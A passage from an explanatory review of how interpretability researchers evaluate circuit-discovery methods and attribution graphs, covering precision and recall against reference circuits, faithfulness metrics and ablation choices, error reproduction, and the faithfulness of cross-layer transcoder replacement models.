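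Seth and colleagues report recall and Jaccard overlap, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Together these give the precision. EAP's recall of 0.600 means that it found 9 of the 15 reference heads. Its Jaccard overlap of 0.429 is 9/21, so 21 heads appear on at least one list. Six of those are not on the reference list, so EAP reported 15 heads in total and its precision is 9/15, or 60%. The same calculation works for the other algorithms, and their precision also equals their recall because every list has 15 heads.

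| Algorithm | Reference heads found | Other parts reported | Precision and recall | Patching faithfulness | Ablation faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 6 | 60% | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 6 | 60% | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 5 | 67% | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 10 | 33% | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 | 13 | 13% | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 | 15 | 0% | 0.894 | 1.000 |

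Taken at face value, 40% of EAP's list is false positives. ACDC did only slightly better than chance, since 15 parts drawn at random from the model's 156 heads and MLP layers would include 1.4 reference heads on average.

ACDC's low score is probably weak evidence about how well it searches. Seth and colleagues attribute the score to converting ACDC's edges, which vary in number, into a fixed number of parts. The resulting list includes all twelve heads in layer 10, which looks more like an artefact of the conversion than twelve separate findings. When Khadka kept ACDC's edges as they were, ACDC found the smallest circuit with at least 90% faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

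CD-T is the most striking case because it has perfect ablation faithfulness yet lists none of the reference heads. Twelve of its 15 entries are MLP layers, which is every MLP layer in GPT-2 small, so only three places are left for heads.

The faithfulness scores also seem to come from much larger circuits than these lists. In the library's other tests, the same setting kept 70% of the parts, which here would be about 109 of 156. Even if CD-T had kept all twelve MLP layers and 97 heads chosen at random, its circuit would contain about ten of the 15 reference heads. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 small can do the task without the reference heads.

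CD-T did far better in its developers' own tests. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the circuits it found with ones found by hand for IOI, choosing a later year and completing Python documentation. Its AUROC averaged 97%, higher than ACDC's or EAP's, and it was particularly good at finding negative and supporting heads.

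The two results can both be correct. Hsu and colleagues ranked only attention heads, and AUROC depends on the whole ranking. Suppose CD-T ranks three wrong heads first, followed by all 15 reference heads. Each reference head then outranks 126 of the other 129 heads, which gives an AUROC of 126/129, or 98%. If the twelve MLP layers are added above all the heads and only the top 15 parts count, recall is zero. The actual ranking may be different, and the two teams used different implementations, but the example shows how much the scoring rule can matter.

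The CircuitKIT comparison covers one task, one model and one random seed. Its answer key contains only attention heads, and finding or missing a single head changes recall by almost seven percentage points. The comparison supports a large gap between the EAP family and the other algorithms under this scoring rule, but not a ranking within the family.

### When a mismatch is not a mistake

Some of EAP's six apparent false positives may be correct. One is the first MLP layer, which the key excludes because it lists only heads. The key also has 15 heads, while Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26, and the classes that Seth and colleagues list omit negative name movers. If the other five parts all belong to the original circuit, EAP's precision rises from 60% to 14/15, or 93%. The real figure could be anywhere in that range, or higher if the first MLP layer also counts.

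An algorithm may also find a different set of parts that does the same work. Backup name movers can take over from the ordinary ones, so a circuit with either group may reproduce much of the behaviour. Makou and colleagues argue more generally that different circuits can reflect one mechanism. If researchers compare results with only one known circuit, they count the alternative as wrong, even though both circuits may describe something the model can do. To settle such a case, they have to experiment on the disputed parts, preferably with the known backups switched off.

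High recall can be misleading too, because a large circuit will contain many of the right parts. Khadka trained a single search policy on several behaviours and tested it on new ones. On six of the new behaviours with published components, its circuits contained 42 of the 44. But the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and Khadka does not report precision. Random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviours, so the choice of edges mattered. A more useful baseline for recall would be the number of published components in those random circuits.

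### How few answer keys there are

The hand-found circuits that Khadka lists cover about ten behaviours. Besides IOI, they include repeating an earlier sequence, choosing a later year, completing Python documentation, picking a gendered pronoun, subject–verb agreement, expanding acronyms, simple logic puzzles and multiple choice. Nearly all of these circuits are in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and the original documentation circuit is in a four-layer model. Because the behaviours are well known, an AI agent may reproduce the published findings from memory instead of discovering them.

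Even a well-studied behaviour may not provide a usable reference circuit for checking discovery methods. The induction circuit, which repeats earlier sequences, is one of the best known. Yet when Khadka ranked GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges by EAP-IG, about 16,000 had to be kept before they contained a faithful circuit for induction. Part of the problem may be the ranking, but a short list of important heads can leave out much of what the model needs to reproduce its full output.

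Researchers can make more models with planted circuits, but those made so far are even smaller. InterpBench's IOI model has 24 heads and a residual stream of 64 numbers, compared with 144 heads and 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task, while an ordinary language model uses the same parts for many. Gupta and colleagues see the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on large ones.

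Tests on larger models rely on other measures. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and reported faithfulness and stability, but they compared the circuits with reference heads only in GPT-2 small. MIB includes models with up to 8 billion parameters, but its only planted circuit is in a small model trained for the purpose. None of these tests measures precision or recall in a model close to the size of those companies now deploy.

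## Does a high faithfulness score mean that the circuit is right?

For most behaviours in most models, nobody knows the true circuit, so researchers report faithfulness instead and take a high score as evidence that they have found the right parts. This assumes that better circuits get better scores, which is not always true. The score also depends on how the researcher does the ablation.

### How the score depends on the ablation

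*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole components or single edges, what values they substituted for the ablated ones, and whether they treated word positions separately.

Miller and colleagues then rescored the hand-found IOI circuit. Its published score of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads, with word positions treated separately. Other reasonable choices gave different results:

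- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. With positions treated separately, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for edges.
- Ablating at every position, without regard to where each head acts, lowered the score.
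- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this high when the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore include prompts that score far above 100% and others that score far below it.

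Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. One Tracr model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same in every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the edge seems unnecessary, while zero ablation removes it, which makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference circuit but searched with resample ablation, so their algorithms scored lower for leaving it out. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on resample ablation, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly, though two had been adapted to work on edges.

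Later results also depend on the ablation. When Seth and colleagues compared six algorithms on IOI, EAP-GP scored 1.000 if the rest of the model carried corrupted signals and 0.217 if the rest was removed. Their library, *CircuitKIT* (2026), offers six kinds of check because relying on a single faithfulness score can reverse the ranking of methods. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) reports that circuits found by patching often do their task poorly once the rest of the model is removed.

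The usual formula also causes problems on ordinary questions. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. For one multiple-choice question about marketing, the score was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. The full model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while a circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness was 2.15, mainly because the formula divides by the small gap between the full model's two scores.

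Wu and Barez propose dividing the distance between the circuit's score and the full model's by the same gap, then subtracting the result from 1 and replacing any negative value with 0. The marketing circuit then gets 0, which seems fairer, since the circuit leaned towards the right option and the full model did not. The new score is more stable but still depends on the ablation.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

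In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested on 14 tasks whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits. Four of the tasks have circuits that people worked out by hand: IOI, choosing a later year (Greater-Than), completing Python documentation (Docstring) and expanding acronyms. The other ten are InterpBench tasks with planted circuits. The two circuits in each pair had the same number of parts, so neither could score higher just by being larger.

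Each circuit received two scores:

1. Validation faithfulness measures how close the circuit's output is to the full model's on 100 prompts. The main measure is KL divergence, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
2. Held-out agreement measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resample ablation. The model's mistakes count as answers to reproduce. Greater-Than is an exception, where any later year counts as correct.

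A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness has the lower held-out score.

In the first experiment, which used no discovery algorithm, Geng and colleagues replaced parts of each reference circuit with parts from outside it, changing anywhere from a single part to 75% of the circuit. They then compared the edited circuits in pairs. Under resample ablation, ranking them by faithfulness put between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs in the wrong order on the hand-studied tasks.

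On Greater-Than, the share of circuit pairs misranked rose from 4.4% under resample ablation to 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. But zero ablation is not always the worst choice. In comparisons of the IOI reference circuit with edited versions, it misranked only 3.9% of pairs, while mean ablation misranked 33.9%.

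They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the different circuits each method returned. Edge-SP is a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask for each edge. The table covers the hand-studied tasks. The loss is the average difference in held-out score, in percentage points, within misranked pairs.

| Method | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Loss, resample | Loss, zero |
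|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 | 11.8 |

Even under resample ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Replacing KL divergence with logit difference or probability difference had little effect. On the InterpBench tasks, the rates under resample ablation were lower, between 2.5% and 16.2%.

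However, the losses under resample ablation are small. Repeated runs of one method often return circuits of similar quality. The held-out score comes from 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals each, so a gap of one percentage point is three answers out of 300, and some of these reversals are probably chance. Resample ablation mostly misranks circuits that are nearly tied. In the first experiment, 12% of the pairs it misranked on the hand-studied tasks had a gap of at least five points, compared with 65% for zero ablation, which often favours a much worse circuit.

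### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking partly to what they call context distortion. Ablating the parts outside a circuit also gives the parts inside it inputs they don't normally receive.

Suppose circuit A contains a head that copies the right name only if an MLP layer outside the circuit sends it a supporting signal. The full model provides this signal, but the faithfulness test replaces it with zero or with its value from another prompt, so the head copies nothing. Circuit B contains a cruder head that doesn't need the signal. B can then score higher than A, even though the model normally relies more on the head in A.

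To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the discovery methods' output that were misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a percentage point. They kept the circuits the same but restored some of the signals outside them to their values when the full model reads the same prompt. They tried up to 50 sets of connections per pair, then checked whether the restorations that worked also worked on the held-out prompts.

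In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one restoration made the better circuit score higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

This shows that small changes in context can decide which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that distortion is the main cause of misranking, because the search had up to 50 chances to reverse each pair and the pairs were often close. A useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them.

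Restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, someone could argue that the MLP layer belongs in circuit A, so A's low score is justified. It is hard to tell whether a low score comes from distortion or from an incomplete circuit, and Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without changing its context.

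### Is held-out agreement a fair yardstick?

Held-out agreement is also measured using resample ablation, so context distortion could affect it too. A circuit might match the model's answers more often simply because it is less disrupted by activations from other prompts.

Geng and colleagues give several reasons for using the test anyway. Keeping one test fixed lets them compare every ablation and score against the same ordering. The test is based on circuits' answers, so it does not penalise a circuit that behaves like the model but differs from the reference. Agreement also falls when a circuit is known to be damaged. The IOI reference circuit agrees with the model on 99% of prompts, but versions with 75% of their edges replaced agree on only 48%. The planted circuits all score at least 97%.

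The measure works less well on some other tasks. The Docstring reference circuit gives the same answer as the model on only 34% of prompts. On one InterpBench task, circuits with 75% of their edges replaced still give the same answer as the model on 90% of prompts. Geng and colleagues also point out that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the same mechanism.

When a yardstick uses resample ablation, faithfulness under resample ablation should agree with it more often than faithfulness under zero ablation does. The jump from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that the two ablations favour different circuits, but not which ablation is right.

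Geng and colleagues made 1,769 comparisons between planted circuits, which are known to be correct, and edited versions of them. Under resample ablation, the two scores disagreed about which circuit was better in 50 comparisons (3%), always with a gap of less than five points. Under zero ablation, they disagreed in 539 (30%), and the gap was at least five points in 364 of these. Every planted circuit agrees with the model at least 97% of the time, so an edited circuit cannot be five points better. Zero ablation must therefore have scored the edited circuit higher in those 364 comparisons even though it was worse.

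Even this comparison favours resample ablation somewhat, because Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models to withstand having activations replaced with those from other inputs, not with zeros. Still, faithfulness under resample ablation seems fairly good for distinguishing a correct circuit from a damaged one. It is less reliable for choosing among several imperfect circuits, as a real search usually requires.

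### Right answers and wrong answers

An explanation of a model should also cover its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often circuits give the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. A circuit reproduces an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. The table shows their results for IOI in GPT-2 small under mean ablation.

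| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The answer can only be one of two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's error gives the right answer. These circuits are therefore right on 58% to 89% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces the most errors, but it contains about a fifth of all the edges.

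Average scores hide this problem because errors are rare. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time. The IOI reference circuit could therefore fail to reproduce nearly all of the model's errors and still reach the 99% agreement that Geng and colleagues found.

A shortage of errors during the search may explain only part of the gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and its agreement on errors. Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI, which raised error agreement from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. The gap also appeared on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, where errors made up 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3%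 of the correct answers and 54.4% of the errors.

Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can flip. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For one Llama circuit on ARC-Challenge, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% overall to 46.7% on the close ones, below the 54.9% for errors, so closeness can explain the gap there. On IOI, every circuit in the table still showed a gap after this comparison.

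An EAP-IG circuit with 500 edges on the Docstring task is an exception. Under mean ablation, it reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. These rates are similar, but the circuit disagreed with the model on about a third of each.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. They added 63 combinations of a head and a word position and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, well above the results for random additions, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts, so an average over all 26,000 would hardly have changed.

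Part of the missing computation involves the object being given, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". The added heads pick up information about the object, which changes how the S-inhibition heads work. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with the corresponding information from "snack", the circuit again predicted the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. The original account of the circuit explains how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task, but it gives the object no role and so leaves out an influence that can make the model fail.

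### What can the model do without the circuit?

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit can do the task alone. The complement test, also called completeness or necessity, removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the model can still do the task. On the scale in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, where 0 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as ablating the whole model.

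This can reveal backup routes that a faithful circuit leaves out, which is why Chen and colleagues used it in the IOI experiments described earlier.

The complement test has the opposite weakness when two parts must work together. Removing either input of an AND gate stops the gate from working, so a circuit that contains only one of them can pass. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate, and that the reverse holds for the smallest circuit with the best possible complement result. The two tests therefore catch different omissions, and a circuit should pass both.

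Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used a strict version of the complement test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They removed each circuit and tested whether the remaining model's score on a prompt was statistically independent of the full model's score. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remaining model should score no better on prompts where the full model scores well than on other prompts.

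Two compiled Tracr circuits and the induction circuit passed the test by Shi and colleagues. The hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring failed, so the rest of the model still contained information relevant to those tasks. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the test found no relationship between the rest of the model and the task. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a relationship that exists.

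A simple drop in performance is easier to achieve. Punzo and colleagues found that corrupting the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four of their models, although the circuits that could do the task alone were far larger. A circuit containing those 20 edges would probably pass a simple complement test even if many of its other edges were wrong.

The choice of ablation matters here too. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when they used signals from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

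According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, sufficient for a behaviour and necessary for it at the same time, and a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

### Finding and checking a circuit with the same ablations

ACDC and EAP both choose edges by the effect of corrupting them, which ACDC measures and EAP estimates. High faithfulness under the same ablation therefore mainly confirms that the search did what it was designed to do. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) calls this validation circularity and lists it among the limitations of its own method.

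Choosing the best of many candidates adds another bias. Suppose a search scores 1,000 circuits that all have a true faithfulness of 0.80, and the limited number of prompts adds independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest score will be about 0.90 by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes error bounds that stay valid when researchers keep testing and revising candidates. Scoring the chosen circuit on new prompts also removes this bias, but it does not help if the ablation is misleading.

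A patch can affect the output through a dormant pathway, a route the model does not normally use. The effect is real, and the same patch may reproduce it on new prompts, but it is weak evidence of how the model usually works. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists this as one possibility that a measured patching effect cannot rule out.

Khadka rewarded a search agent partly for finding faithful circuits, and warns that a high score could be an artefact of that reward. So Khadka also checks whether the circuits contain published components, whether removing the circuits destroys the behaviour, and whether random circuits of the same size do worse. The last two checks again rely on ablation. The published components come from outside the search, but researchers found many of them by patching.

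A check is more informative if a circuit can fail it even when the search has worked as intended. A good example is checking whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors. In their IOI tests, Zhang and colleagues used ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning to search for circuits that matched the model's full output, including on prompts it got wrong, but the resulting circuits still failed to reproduce most of its mistakes.

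## How faithful are attribution graphs to the model they describe?

The algorithms covered so far mostly search for heads, MLP layers and edges over a set of prompts, whereas an attribution graph connects features on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known method for building these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their graphs describe a copy of the target model in which features replace the MLP layers, so a graph can be accurate about the copy but wrong about the target model.

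### Building the copy

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer, but a CLT covers all of them together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

estimate₃ = W₁→₃ a₁ + W₂→₃ a₂ + W₃→₃ a₃

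Here a₁ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and W₁→₃ holds the directions those features write at layer 3. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

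The second step is to build a replacement model by substituting the CLT for the MLP layers. Each layer now receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it, so errors can build up. In the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most probable next token matched the target model's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the target model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excludes easy cases as well as the target model's mistakes, so 50% is not an average over ordinary text.

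The match rate varies a lot with the model and the prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from the paper's own tasks.

### Making it match on one prompt

A copy that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the target model's answer. The third step therefore builds a *local* replacement model for the prompt under study. Ameisen and colleagues run the target model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends, the factors the model uses to rescale its signals, and the gap between each MLP layer's real output and the CLT's estimate. The copy then reuses the recorded attention and scaling and adds the gaps back as fixed error terms, so all its signals match the target model's exactly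 on that prompt.

Fixing the attention and scaling also makes the fourth step, computing the edges, straightforward. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The value of an edge from a feature is

edge = activation of the source × weight

The weight measures how closely the directions the source writes match the direction the target reads, summed over every route through the residual stream and the recorded attention. A feature is active if its total input, the sum of its incoming edges, exceeds its threshold.

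Suppose a model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a much simplified graph has three nodes: a "Dallas" feature, a "Texas" feature and the output "Austin". The Dallas feature has an activation of 2.

| Edge | Source activation | Weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Dallas → "Austin" | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 3 | 1 | 3 |

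The Texas feature receives an input of 3, so its activation is 3, and the logit for "Austin" is 1 + 3 = 4. A quarter of this comes directly from Dallas and three quarters comes through Texas. According to the graph, halving the Dallas feature should reduce Texas to 1.5 and the logit to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, provided that 1.5 is still above the Texas feature's threshold.

Suppose the CLT has captured the Dallas–Texas link less well, with a weight of 1. Dallas then supplies only 2 of the 3 units that Texas receives, and an error term supplies the third. The logit is still exactly 4, but error terms have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace that unit further back. If the Dallas feature itself is fully explained, the share of the output that leads back to the prompt is 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4.

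This share is the replacement score. A second score, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's direct input comes from features and tokens rather than errors. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training CLTs, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but both the models and the dictionaries are different.

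### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is to prune the graph. The algorithm adds up each node's influence on the output over all direct and indirect paths, then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. It prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

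For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand and usually present a diagram with far fewer boxes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately do not measure the completeness of these diagrams.

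Pruning can also make the graph misleading. The algorithm ignores edge signs when it calculates influence, so two strong paths that cancel each other out both look important.

### Why an exact match proves little

The exact match on one prompt comes from the error terms. A CLT whose features wrote nothing would also match exactly, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP layer. The replacement score would reveal this extreme case, but a high score doesn't show that the features do what the target model does.

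In the first version of the Dallas example, suppose the target model's MLP layer writes its Texas signal in response to something other than Dallas in the prompt. The target model and the copy both give "Austin" a logit of 4. Halving the Dallas signal lowers the copy's logit to 2 but the target model's only to 3.5, because the target model's Texas signal stays at 3. Only changing the input or an internal signal can reveal this difference. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for the extent to which the two models respond alike to such changes.

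A transcoder can be accurate on average and still compute a layer's outputs differently from the layer itself. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The transcoder normally learned the layer's own method, with one feature for positive and one for negative values at each position. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single input, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a new feature that detected this input and produced all three nonzero outputs at once, which the layer computes separately.

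The sparsity penalty encourages the transcoder to memorise an input with a single feature, because one active feature is penalised less than three. The original layer has no such memory of that input. Changing one number in the input affects only the output at the same position in the layer, but all three outputs in the transcoder. Olah removed the memorising feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the layer does, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes these results, which come from a toy problem, as preliminary.

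CLTs carry an additional risk because their features can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a CLT can replace a chain of steps with separate one-step connections. In the Dallas example, it could connect Dallas to Texas and Dallas to "Austin" but leave out the step from Texas to "Austin".

Ameisen and colleagues' penalty gives some reason to expect this, because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. One feature that writes a direction of length 1 at each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such direction have lengths that add up to 4. For equally strong features, the penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to more layers than when new features activate later.

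Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of an unfaithful graph in a real model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph did not show this. Its average path had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, which made it easier to read, but if the model uses the longer chain, the CLT graph is wrong about how the model reaches the answer.

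### Changing features in the target model

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the model it describes. They change the part of the model's MLP outputs that corresponds to a feature, then measure the effect on other features and on the model's answer.

Weakening the Dallas feature's output lowers the input to the Texas feature almost automatically, because the weight between them is fixed. The experiment is informative because it shows whether the target model's MLP layers then write less of the Texas signal and make "Austin" less likely.

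In one test, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. The sizes of these changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This is fairly strong agreement, but the test did not check whether the graphs were right about which features strengthen or weaken others. Some of the agreement may also come from the nearly automatic direct effects.

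A stricter test made the same change in the local replacement model and the target model, then compared all their signals. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement worsened with each further layer, especially on the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better but did somewhat worse on this test, so a lower reconstruction error does not reliably show that the replacement model has the right mechanism.

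Case studies also found deviations from the graphs. Haiku correctly answers "36+59=" with 95, and its graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, with the last digit coming from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment supports a separate path for the last digit, but the graph did not predict the exact result.

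The tests in these case studies are also easier to pass than they may appear. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero is often not enough to change the model's answer, so the researchers have to push them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

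### Can interventions answer the objection?

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that matching outputs cannot show that a copy of a model uses the same mechanism as the target model, because two different mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test. The readable parts of the copy might therefore correspond to nothing in the target model.

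The best way to check a graph's faithfulness is to run an experiment on the target model itself, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found a group of Texas features in Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, and a group of California features in the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the Texas features had no connection to how Haiku chooses a capital.

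Šekrst and Geld accept this as a partial answer, because a graph that misrepresents the target model will tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the researchers are still manipulating the transcoder's features. The swap shows that Haiku contains signals for states and can use them to choose a capital, but not that the graph gives each edge the right strength or includes every route to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning exists in Haiku alongside a more direct shortcut.

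### What the graphs leave out

The largest gap is attention. A local replacement model reuses the recorded attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between words but not why. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally". It omits the important step, in which attention heads look for whatever followed "Aunt" before.

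For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking B as the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". They also held attention fixed in the perturbation tests, so those tests could not reveal the problem.

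The IOI circuit would probably be difficult too. Its S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, but an attribution graph treats attention patterns as given. ACDC and EAP can include such connections because their graphs have separate edges into each head's query and key. Switching from heads to features can therefore lose part of a mechanism that the older methods can find.

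Graphs also omit inactive features by default. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question, a researcher has to know that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

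Error terms can also hide a mechanism. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku to write malware, it refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate of usefulness, not an accuracy rate. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these show only a small part of what the model does. Failures can also be hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word Haiku was planning to use. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the CLT may have had no feature for the word.

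### A test on a known mechanism

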